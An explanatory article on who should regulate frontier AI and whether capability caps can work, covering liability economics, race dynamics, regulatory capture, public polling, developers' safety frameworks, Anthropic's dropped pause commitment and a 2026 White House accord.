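# Who should regulate artificial intelligence, and can a government cap on AI capability work?

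## What it means to limit an AI system, and who could do it

AI regulation is the set of rules that limit how people build, release and use artificial intelligence systems. Developers, the companies that train AI models, write some of these rules for themselves, and governments write others. People debate whether developers, governments or both together should set the limits, and whether the law can cap capability by forbidding any system above a certain level.

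A model's capability is what it can do when someone uses it skillfully, whether or not its developer allows it. A developer may train a chatbot to refuse to write computer viruses, but if a persistent user can get around the refusal and obtain a working virus, the chatbot already had the capability to write one.

The debate mostly concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. A single general-purpose model can draft a contract, answer a chemistry question and write software. Because the most capable models are soon surpassed, laws define frontier models by measurable quantities, such as the amount of computation used in training or the money the developer spent.

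Suppose a developer trains a new general-purpose model and discovers that it is very good at finding flaws in software, including some that let an intruder read a computer's files or take it over. The same skill can help a company repair such flaws in its own product or help a criminal who finds them first break in. Real systems are already considerably skilled at this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review by more than 100 independent experts, describes a competition in which an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. A model can also develop such a skill without its developer aiming for it, because some capabilities arise unexpectedly in training and are not easy to predict even with full knowledge of how the training was set up.

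### From chips to customers

Building a frontier model takes a great deal of compute. Compute can mean the chips, the data centres that house them and the software that runs them, or the amount of calculation they perform. That amount is counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is a single calculation such as multiplying two numbers. Training a frontier model takes about 10^25 FLOP or more. A chip performing a thousand trillion calculations per second would need more than 300 years to do that many, and 10,000 such chips at full speed would need about twelve days.

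Very few companies can supply the chips. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), a guide for lawmakers, puts Nvidia's share of the market for AI chip design at 80 to 95%, and a single firm, ASML, makes the lithography machines that the leading chip factories need. A government that wants to limit AI at this stage can ban chip sales to certain countries or require the owners of large computing clusters to report them. These tools are blunt because a developer without chips can train neither the flaw-finding model nor a model for medical research.

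The developer also needs data, which it gathers from across the internet and then cleans. Rules at this stage can govern whose data a developer may use and with whose consent. Developers can also filter out dangerous material, such as instructions for breaking into computers. Filtering may not achieve much for the flaw-finding model, because a model has to learn from code to write it, and systems that write working code can also help write malicious code.

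Pre-training, the stage that needs the most compute, runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. The model processes billions or trillions of examples, and the training software reduces its mistakes by adjusting its weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it. A limit at this stage can cap the FLOP used in one training run, require a licence before the run begins or give an official the power to halt it. A limit based on the flaw-finding skill is harder to write because there is no skill to measure when the run begins.

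Post-training then refines the model for particular kinds of work. A developer might reward it for producing code that runs correctly, a method called reinforcement learning, and alternate between training and testing until the results are good enough. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when the model is used, so a model can improve considerably after its largest training run is over. The developer is also likely to notice the skill at finding flaws during testing, for instance by giving the model programs with known flaws and counting how many it finds. A rule can require such tests and specify who must run them and what must happen after a high score.

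Before any customer sees the model, the developer's own staff may put it to work. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. Employees often use versions without the usual refusals, and the model may have permission to read the company's code, run programs on its servers and start new training runs. In the example, staff could have the model search the company's own systems for flaws and write code for its successor. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, would begin during internal deployment, out of public view. In its primer *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), the research group Apollo Research expects developers to use the most advanced future systems internally before anyone else has them.

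Rules can limit a developer's internal use of AI by requiring a risk assessment first, imposing a wait before a new model may help build the next one (a deployment lag), or restricting the share of the developer's computing power that goes into building better AI (an R&D compute cap). Kwon and Casper examined American and European rules from 2025 and found that obligations apply mainly at release, although the California and New York laws do mention internal use.

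Release gives outsiders access to a model. Before that, the developer usually builds the model into a product with a chat window, filters that block harmful requests and software that lets the model use tools. The developer can keep the model on computers it controls and let customers use it over the internet, or it can make the model open-weight by publishing the weights, which lets anyone download, run and modify it. The developer can withdraw a model it hosts but cannot recall copies that people have downloaded. Limits on release can therefore cover the form of access as well as the date. A regulator might let security teams use the flaw-finding model over the internet but forbid the developer to publish its weights.

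Once customers have the model, rules can restrict what they do with it, require companies to report serious incidents, or allow the government to shut the model down. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a bill that would let the US Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies.

One company can operate at several of these points. Google rents out computing power, holds a large amount of data through YouTube, trains models and sells products built on them. Rules for "developers" and rules for "deployers", the companies that offer AI products to users, may apply to the same company.

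### What each kind of limit demands

Lawmakers can choose among several kinds of limit, and these ask quite different things of the company with the flaw-finding model.

| Kind of limit | What it requires | Effect on the flaw-finding model |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to disclose | The developer reports facts about the model, its risks and its safeguards | The developer reveals the skill and may carry on |
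| Duty to test | The developer, or an outsider, runs tests at a set point | Someone has to measure the skill |
| Approval before release | A regulator gives permission before outsiders get access | The model stays inside the company until the regulator agrees |
| Ban on particular uses | Nobody may use a model for certain purposes | A bank may search its own software for flaws, and a thief may not search the bank's |
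| Liability after harm | Whoever is legally responsible pays for the damage | The developer may owe money if criminals use the model to shut down a hospital |
| Capability cap | No system may exceed a set level, or may do so only after a set time or condition | If the skill is above the line, the developer may not build or keep the model in that form |

Under a capability cap, a developer can break the law because its model is too capable, even if it publishes everything it knows about the model, tests it thoroughly, keeps it away from criminals and harms nobody. The most similar rule is approval before release. A regulator that rejected every model above a certain score would in effect cap what the public can use, but the developer could still own the stronger model and let its own staff use it.

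A cap can also be looser than a permanent ceiling. The law could forbid models above a certain flaw-finding score until a regulator is satisfied that safeguards are adequate. Or it could let scores rise slowly, by limiting the computing power developers use for research or making them wait between models. A capability cap applies to what the finished model can do, so it differs from a limit on training FLOP, the number of calculations used to train the model. Legislators may still use FLOP as a substitute, because counting calculations is easier than measuring skill.

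Limits also differ in timing. Curl and Rozenshtein distinguish rules that prevent harm, such as licensing, testing before release and restrictions on capability, from rules that respond to it, such as incident reports. Liability does some of both, since a developer that fears a lawsuit has a reason to take care beforehand. To prevent a harm, lawmakers have to predict it, and they may forbid harmless things. Waiting lets them learn from what happened, but only after someone has been harmed. An attack on a power grid through a newly found flaw could be over before a court or an agency could act.

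### Who writes, checks and punishes

Any limit involves three jobs: writing the rule, checking that people follow it and punishing those who don't. Regulatory arrangements differ in who does each job.

Under self-regulation, developers do all three. They usually do so through a safety framework, a published policy that sets out which capabilities will trigger which safeguards. For example, a framework might require the company to restrict a model to customers whose identity it has checked if the model can find security flaws as well as a professional attacker. The company decides whether the model has reached that point, and it can rewrite the policy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counted twelve companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025.

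Government regulation gives the three jobs to the state. The United States regulates nuclear power this way, with federal inspectors stationed at the plants. A government regulator for AI would set a limit on how skilled a model may be at finding flaws, have its own staff examine the model, and fine or close a developer that exceeded the limit.

In shared regulation, the state sets the duties and keeps the power to punish, while industry or outside auditors write the technical details or check compliance. *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* (Beier and MacCarthy, 2026) proposes that a neutral technical agency set standards with advice from industry and civil society, that approved independent auditors apply them, and that a government body issue licences. Under this plan, an auditor would check the flaw-finding model against the standards, and the state could punish a developer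 that lied to the auditor.

Most real arrangements combine self-regulation with outside oversight. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models, leaves developers to write their own safety frameworks but lets the state's attorney general sue them for up to $1 million if they fail to follow those frameworks. Even voluntary schemes often bring in outside auditors, though their findings may have no legal force.

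As of December 2026, the United States has a voluntary federal accord, which President Trump and leaders of major AI companies signed in September (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The European Union, California and New York have enacted binding laws that rely heavily on disclosure, and Illinois has added a yearly outside audit. Other proposals go further, but none of them is yet law. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, would forbid AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive ability across a broad range of tasks. Representative Ro Khanna plans a ban on self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist (Stan, 2026, *'Civilizational extinction risk'*). A California bill, SB 27, would let a state agency slow the growth of capability by limiting the computing power that developers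 use for frontier research (Newsweek, 2026, *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, thinks the bill could also lead to absolute limits.

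## What developers and governments each do well and badly as regulators

A developer usually knows its own model better than any official does, and it stands to lose a lot of money if the model causes a disaster. If knowledge and self-interest were enough to make developers careful, governments could leave AI safety to them and let courts award damages when something went wrong. Economists can say fairly precisely when that approach works.

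### When the threat of a lawsuit is enough

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) compares liability for accidents with safety rules set in advance. The better choice depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the party at fault could pay for all the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run.

Liability leaves decisions about precautions to companies, which is an advantage if they understand the risks better than officials do. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) shows that a regulator who cannot tell dangerous firms from safe ones has to set one standard based on the average risk, so the safest firms spend too much on precautions and the most dangerous spend too little. Frontier developers know more than officials about how they trained and tested their models. But training can produce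 skills that nobody predicted, and a government may know things that a developer doesn't, such as which criminal groups are trying to break into power grids. A company that underestimates a danger will take too little care even if it expects to pay for every accident.

Victims can only sue a company they can identify. If thieves use an AI model to find a flaw in a hospital's software, the hospital may never learn which model they used. Courts can make up for this by raising damages. If only one victim in four sues, a company that pays each of them four times the harm will pay, on average, for all the harm it causes (Shavell, *Liability for Accidents*, 2008). Some harms from AI are easier to trace. Hadfield and Freedman, in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, point out that plaintiffs are already suing developers over chatbots that allegedly contributed to self-harm.

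Shavell cites estimates that getting one dollar to a victim through a lawsuit takes a dollar or more in legal and other costs. Those costs arise only after an accident, though, while a regulator has to pay its inspectors every year. This favours liability for an activity like driving, where a regulator would have to inspect millions of people. Very few companies train frontier models, so a government could inspect them all cheaply compared with the harm at stake.

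The ability to pay matters most for frontier AI, because the worst accidents could cost far more than any company owns. Suppose a precaution costs $50 billion and cuts the chance of a $10 trillion accident from 2% to 1%. The expected damage to society falls from $200 billion to $100 billion, which is twice the cost of the precaution. But if the company has only $1 trillion to lose, its own expected loss falls from $20 billion to $10 billion. It would spend $50 billion to save $10 billion, so it declines, even if it is well informed and obeys the law.

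In Shavell's notation, a company that spends *x* on care has a probability *p(x)* of causing harm *h*. Society wants to minimise *x + p(x)h*, the cost of care plus the expected harm. The company minimises *x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)*, where *q* is the chance that a victim sues and *y* is everything the company owns. The company and society want the same level of care only if a lawsuit is certain and the company can pay in full. In the example, the company would have to own at least $5 trillion for the precaution to be worth its cost, or $10 trillion if there were only an even chance of a lawsuit. Higher damages would not help, because the company cannot lose more than it owns.

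Insurance could help if the law forced developers to insure themselves fully and insurers charged careless developers more. Hadfield and Freedman doubt that insurers can price AI risks until governments set clear liability rules, and it is hard to see who would insure a $10 trillion loss. Nobody knows the real probabilities to within a percentage point, but the argument holds whenever the possible harm is much larger than the company's value.

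Most lawsuits over accidents are also decided under a negligence rule, so a company pays only if it took less care than the courts require. Shavell notes that this gives careful companies no reason to do less of a risky activity, and that courts would find it hard to judge decisions about research and development. A court that can assess whether a developer tested its model properly would still struggle to say whether the developer should have built the model at all, which is the decision a capability cap would take away from the developer.

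Shavell found it best to combine liability with regulation for harms that companies can largely pay for. The state can set a fairly modest standard, and the fear of lawsuits pushes the more dangerous firms to take more care than it requires. When companies can pay for only a small part of the harm, liability adds nothing, so safety depends on regulation alone.

### How competition can make developers less careful

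Rivals can push a developer to take risks it would otherwise avoid. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c − s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability *1 − s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at *1 − e*, where *e* measures how hostile the teams are to each other. When *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad to a team as a disaster.

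In the case where none of the *n* teams knows any team's capability, including its own, a team that cuts its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε/µ*. Winning is worth *s × e* more to it than losing, so the expected gain is *εse/µ*. The cut also adds *ε* to the chance of disaster if the team wins, which has probability 1/*n*, so the expected loss is *ε/n*. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, which gives a safety level of *s = µ/(en)*, or complete safety if the result is more than 1.

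Every extra rival lowers *s*. In a crowded race a team is unlikely to win, so it has less reason to worry about what would happen if it won with an unsafe system. A shortcut still improves its chances by as much as before. With *µ* set to 1, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Hostility (*e*) | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
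|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Information is dangerous in this model because a team can use it to work out when it needs to take risks. A team that knows it is weak has to cut corners to have any chance of winning. If all capabilities are public, a leader with a rival close behind has to cut its precautions to stay in front, and only a leader with a big lead can keep them. This is a problem for governments, because requiring teams to disclose their capabilities would show rivals how close they are to each other. But Armstrong and colleagues accept that secrecy makes it harder for teams to trust each other enough to reach an agreement.

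The percentages are not forecasts. The model has a single race with one winner, while real developers release one AI system after another and can learn from small accidents. It assumes that safety always slows development, and it leaves out courts, regulators and customers who prefer a reliable product. Armstrong and colleagues mention that real teams would have only a rough idea of each other's capabilities and might dislike some rivals more than others. Still, the basic incentive is realistic. A developer that wants to be careful may cut corners anyway because it can't be sure that its rivals will be careful too. A binding rule for all of them would remove that worry.

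### The "race to the top"

Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that competition can also make developers safer, through what he calls a "race to the top". When a developer publishes its safety techniques, others adopt them. Its good practices also attract talented people, so other companies copy those practices to compete for staff. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then nearly always take more interest in that practice.

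In the race model's terms, precautions would then raise a team's score. That is plausible for precautions that outsiders can see. A job candidate can find out whether a company publishes safety research, but not how thoroughly it tested a model its staff began using last week. Amodei's evidence is also mostly his own experience of recruiting. He accepts that commercial competition can drive a race to the bottom as well, and admits there is a tension in Anthropic's strategy, because the leading company has the most influence over the others but speeds up the whole field by staying ahead.

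In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) responds to an essay in which Amodei called for slower AI development. Karpf thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but comes second to commercial ambition. Anthropic was winning the competition for customers and preparing to sell shares to the public, and Karpf expects it to revise its proposals whenever they get in its way. Amodei compared placing outside evaluators inside AI companies to placing government supervisors inside banks. Karpf answers that the bank supervisors are there only because the law requires them.

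By November, Amodei was proposing legislation to require risk assessments, audits and outside evaluators, and to limit the speed of AI development. He and Karpf now both want binding rules of some kind, but they still disagree about how much a company with a stake in those rules should shape them. Karpf's objection applies even to a sincere executive, because outsiders can't check that sincerity and the next chief executive may not share it.

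### What governments do badly

Governments can make things worse with a badly aimed rule. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) modelled a developer that makes a general-purpose model and a specialist firm that adapts it, for instance into a tool for hospitals. Both spend money on safety and share the revenue, which rises with the safety of the finished product. In the simplest version, with equal costs and an even split, each contributes 0.25 units of safety, for a total of 0.5.

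Now suppose a regulator requires the specialist to deliver a product with safety of at least 0.4, and places no duty on the developer. The developer does best by spending nothing on safety, because the specialist must reach 0.4 to sell anything. The specialist reaches 0.4 and stops there, so the product is less safe than it was with no rule. A law that covers only the uses of AI, in hospitals or banks for example, could have this effect on frontier developers.

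A rule that covers both companies can do much better. If it requires the developer to reach a safety level of 0.5 and the specialist to raise the product to 1, safety doubles and each company's profit rises by a third. The companies could not rely on an agreement without a law, because the specialist would gain by skimping on safety at the end. These results assume that customers pay more for safer products and that the regulator sets sensible levels and punishes violations strictly.

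Picking sensible levels takes knowledge that governments often lack. Hadfield and Freedman call this the "technical deficit". Companies hold much of the information officials would need to turn a public demand for safe AI into a workable test, and they often keep it secret. Their products also change within weeks or months. In June 2026, an advocate of self-regulation argued in City Journal, the magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute, that nobody in government can or should try to work out the rules. The essay quotes law professor Aram Gavoor's complaint that "regulatory text ages faster than the technology it purports to discipline".

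The essay also gives examples of governments acting slowly, such as the 50 years between the Wright brothers and the founding of the US Federal Aviation Administration. That example is a little unfair, since Congress began regulating commercial aviation in 1926. Gavoor observes that companies regulate themselves partly to keep the government from stepping in. If so, self-regulation needs a government that could credibly step in.

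### Are developers asking for rules that suit them?

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. Lack of knowledge makes it more likely. Wong's *Regulatory gaps and democratic oversight* warns that officials without technical skills can become dependent on the companies they regulate, and that governments may turn principles written by companies into law. The largest companies have the most money for research and lobbying, so they tend to dominate the discussion. People may also move between regulators and companies. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and expects poorly paid outside evaluators to apply for them. Such salaries would tempt government inspectors too.

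David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of using fear to pursue regulatory capture at the expense of start-ups. Regulation can favour large companies, because a team of compliance lawyers costs a giant company very little compared with its revenue but could ruin a small one. Some of the evidence also fits Sacks's accusation. Karpf points out that Amodei wants the law to require testing and auditing that Anthropic already does, so the law would cost Anthropic less than it would cost its competitors. Karpf also cites Lina Khan, a former head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who thinks the commission could do much more with its existing powers to hold AI companies liable for harm.

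Other evidence weighs against the idea that AI companies support safety laws to limit competition. Most start-ups never reach the compute or spending thresholds in frontier laws. The industry is also divided. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that the AI industry made Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's frontier AI law, a top target during his failed run for Congress. Companies that expected safety laws to protect them from competition would have little reason to fight him. Laufer and colleagues suggest that a company might ask for rules for a more innocent reason, to make its business partners be careful too.

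Sacks's charge is therefore a good reason to read a proposed law closely, but not to reject every law that a developer supports, because a rule can benefit both Anthropic and the public. A rule deserves more suspicion if it burdens small developers that pose little danger, lets large developers rewrite the thresholds, or protects them from lawsuits. Companies that lobby against all regulation also have their own interests.

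### Who may accept a risk for everyone else?

Even an honest and well-informed developer isn't entitled to decide how much danger other people should live with. Its engineers may be able to estimate that there is a 1% chance of a $10 trillion accident, but someone still has to decide whether that risk is acceptable in return for, say, faster medical research. Customers who buy a risky product have at least agreed to buy it, whereas most of the people a large AI accident would hurt have no contract with the developer and no say in its decisions.

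Hadfield and Freedman say self-regulation has a "democratic deficit" because developers who decide which risks to take are choosing values for everyone else, while answering mainly to their shareholders. In their view, only a government can make such a choice legitimately, because citizens can hold it to account. Freedman heads the organisation Fathom, and the essay also argues for government-licensed private verifiers, but the argument about legitimacy doesn't depend on that proposal.

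Governments have a limited claim to regulate AI because they answer to their own citizens, and an AI accident could harm people in other countries who never voted for them. Even where elected officials have the right to decide, they may decide badly, by accepting too much risk to beat a rival country or by using their power over AI against their opponents.

One response is to let the government choose the acceptable level of risk and leave the methods to people with more technical knowledge. Hadfield and Freedman note that governments already limit emissions and accident rates this way. Setting such limits is harder for AI because nobody can yet measure a model's chance of causing a catastrophe as reliably as a chemist can measure a factory's smoke.

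### What Americans tell pollsters

Large majorities of Americans want more regulation. Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 adult citizens in February and March 2026, and 65% said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, 2026) reports that by October the figure was 76% in a University of Southern California survey of 2,980 people, including 68% of Republicans and 73% of people who use AI every day. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of 2,140 adults held that view in September.

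Answers about who should be in charge vary much more. The polling company Verasight asked about it in *What Do American Voters Think About AI Regulation?* (2026) and again two months later in *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026). Fox News polled voters on the subject in December 2025 and again in May (Fox News, 2026). In October, Navigator Research let people choose up to three regulators in *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

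| Poll | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fox News, December 2025, voters | Who should oversee AI? | Tech industry 28%, state governments 26%, Congress 24%, president 11% |
| Verasight, April 2026, 2,840 registered voters | Who should be primarily responsible for the safety of AI? | Developers 43%, government 28%, independent body 26% |
| Fox News, May 2026, 1,002 registered voters | Who should have a great deal of responsibility? | Tech industry 54%, federal government 51%, state governments 39% |
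| Verasight, June 2026, 1,690 adults | Who should have final authority when there is a dispute over AI safety? | US government 49%, AI companies 15% |
| Navigator Research, October 2026 | Which three do you most trust to regulate AI? | Independent experts 48%, new federal agency 33%, AI companies 21%, international organisation 21%, none of those listed 17% |

The wording of the questions explains much of the difference. People can hold a carmaker responsible for safe brakes and still want the government to set the standard. In the April survey that put developers first, 57% of respondents also wanted significant government regulation of AI, and another 34% wanted some. Respondents who want companies and governments to share the work also can't say so when a question allows only one answer. The May poll let voters assign a great deal of responsibility to more than one group, and at least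 some assigned it to both the tech industry and the federal government, since the two shares add up to more than 100%.

Support for government regulation is stronger when pollsters ask about specific powers. In June, 81% of Verasight's respondents thought the government should have the authority to block the release of a system found to pose a risk, and 89% wanted independent reviews of the most powerful models. Only 9% saw the rules that AI companies propose as a genuine attempt to protect the public, while 43% thought the companies designed them mainly for their own benefit. A Harvard and Harris survey found that 74% of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI, according to MediaPost's *Poll* (2026).

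In a February survey for Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026), 67% of adults had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence in companies to develop it responsibly, as The Next Web (2026) reports. The Annenberg survey began on the same day. If both surveys are accurate, at least about three in ten Americans want the government to regulate AI more but don't expect it to do so well.

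In October, 86% of Democrats told the University of Southern California that the government was doing too little about AI, more than any other political group, yet Pew found them more sceptical than Republicans of the government's ability to regulate it. Their distrust may have more to do with the current administration than with government in general, but Labow reports that 39% of adults trust neither party to do a good job on AI.

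Few people have made AI a priority when they vote. Gold describes a September poll of 1,502 registered voters, commissioned by an organisation that Bores founded, in which AI ranked last of 13 issues. But that is changing quickly. Navigator Research found that the share of Americans who put AI among the top five issues for the president and Congress rose from 7% in December 2025 to 21% in October 2026, about the same share as for crime or taxes.

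## Limits that developers set for themselves

Developers began to limit their own frontier models before any law required it. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and within a few months OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks. Each centers on what Anthropic (2026) calls "if-then" commitments, under which a developer applies safeguards if a model has dangerous capabilities.

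### How a safety framework works

The company first names the capabilities that worry it. The February 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* lists four: helping people make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, helping them make new and deadlier kinds, sabotaging the organisations that rely on AI, and automating research, above all research on AI itself. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025 has a similar list and adds models unusually good at manipulating people. The flaw-finding model could therefore trigger safeguards at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, but Anthropic's table of thresholds has no separate row for hacking.

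The developer then sets a threshold. Anthropic's first is reached when a model can significantly help someone with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. OpenAI has two levels for each danger. A "High" model could make existing ways of causing severe harm easier, and a "Critical" model could open up entirely new ones.

The company then tests the model. Quick tests consist of questions, about biology for instance, and Anthropic found that its models now pass most of these tests, so it can no longer use them to argue that the risk is low. But a good score doesn't prove that a novice could use the model to make a weapon in a real laboratory. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more. The results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Google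 DeepMind sets an alert below the threshold to give itself time to prepare.

If the model reaches the threshold, the company adds safeguards or withholds the model. Anthropic first applied its stricter biological safeguards in May 2025. They include classifiers, separate programs that scan requests and answers and block dangerous ones. They also include security measures that make the model's weights harder to steal. When Anthropic has been unsure whether a model has passed a threshold, it has added the safeguards anyway.

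OpenAI requires safeguards before release for models it rates High in capability, and also during development for those it rates Critical. Under its framework, it must halt further development until it has worked out what would make a Critical model safe. This is a self-imposed, conditional cap on capability.

| | Anthropic (February 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
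|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | The company's leaders, with oversight from its board | The company's leaders, advised by an internal safety group; a board committee can overrule them | The company's own governance bodies |
| Who checks? | Outside experts review its risk reports in certain circumstances; Anthropic appoints them | Outside evaluators, when OpenAI thinks a release needs deeper testing | Outside experts, when the company thinks it appropriate |
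| What if a rival goes ahead without similar safeguards? | Anthropic keeps to its own plan, but does not promise to meet the stricter standard it recommends for the whole industry | OpenAI may relax its requirements if it announces the change and judges that overall risk will not rise meaningfully | The company may decline to adopt measures that others have not adopted |

No outsider can veto a release under any of these frameworks. All three companies have also reserved the right to do less if a competitor does less.

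### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's original policy was stricter because its promise to pause did not depend on what anyone else was doing. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind.

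Anthropic removed it on 24 February 2026, reasoning that the danger to the public depends on all developers together. It argued that if one company paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that paused could no longer do useful safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

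The company also gave other reasons. Its thresholds had turned out to be much vaguer than it expected, so it could not use them to persuade governments that a dangerous moment had arrived. The federal government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. And one company alone may be unable to provide some of the safeguards that its most capable future models would need. Anthropic cites RAND, an American think tank, which found that security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. Anthropic could have defined its higher safety levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but it thought that this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

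Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now regard all such promises by AI companies as worthless. Anthropic's argument about rivals is sound but incomplete, and it matches the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which a careful team loses to a careless one. But Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. It withdrew the promise before anyone could see whether it would keep it. A promise to pause is most valuable when pausing would put the company at a serious disadvantage, mainly by letting competitors catch up. If a company will pause only when its competitors do, the public gets very little protection in a close race.

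Anthropic now publishes two things instead of the promise: a list of safety goals, which it calls public targets rather than hard commitments, and a risk report every three to six months. The reports also cover models that only its staff can use, if those models pose significant extra risks. Anthropic has promised to follow some of its industry-wide recommendations when it can be confident that other developers are doing the same. Outsiders now get more information than before, but less assurance about what Anthropic will do with a dangerous model. Anthropic can also change the terms quickly, and had issued three more versions of the policy by the end of May.

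The policy also gives a reason not to rely on policies like it. Anthropic writes that the best way to carry out its recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers and decide whose safety arguments are good enough.

### What happened when Anthropic reached a threshold

The last threshold in Anthropic's table concerns AI that speeds up research. In February, Anthropic's working test was whether a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced in an amended filing for its planned share sale that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

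Anthropic was cautious in acting on a forecast, because a company that waits for proof may find out too late. But under the February policy, reaching the threshold doesn't require the company to stop anything. Anthropic planned to attempt ambitious security research and test its models' behaviour more systematically. It also planned to keep central records of all its important development work, have AI search them for signs of trouble, and publish reports that at least one outside expert would review. It recommended much more for the industry as a whole, including controls strong enough that even its own chief executive could not use a model to cause a catastrophe, but it did not promise to reach that standard alone.

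OpenAI might not have reached the same conclusion from the same facts. Its Critical threshold for self-improvement is either a model that does the work of a superhuman research scientist or a roughly fivefold increase in the speed of progress, sustained for several months. A doubling would fall well short of the second test. When each developer writes its own definitions, the same discovery can cross one company's threshold but not another's.

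### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Elon Musk signed for xAI, and OpenAI sent its president, Greg Brockman. The other four companies sent their chief executives, including Amodei and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general and that, despite its name, the accord covers the frontier models that companies already build.

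The "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" that some commentators discuss from the same week is the same document as the accord. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) gives that as the title of the text the executives signed, which Trump published as the accord.

Each company agreed to set up four layers of controls and audits:

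1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training and after release. They cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and should keep models from breaking into computer systems.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes the same check.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts on them.

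Large companies, especially banks, organise their financial controls in much the same way. The arrangement can work well if the people at each layer know what they are checking for. A bank's auditors use accounting standards that the bank did not write. The accord's auditors will have to check whether controls are "operating as intended", but the developer decides what its controls are intended to do, so weak controls could meet that test.

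The four layers include no capability threshold and no duty to hold a model back while the company fixes a problem. The accord creates no new legal requirements, and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no mechanism to enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding". He named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with misuse, but left out the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive consumers with false promises. Amazon and Microsoft, which signed earlier White House commitments in 2023, are not among the six signatories.

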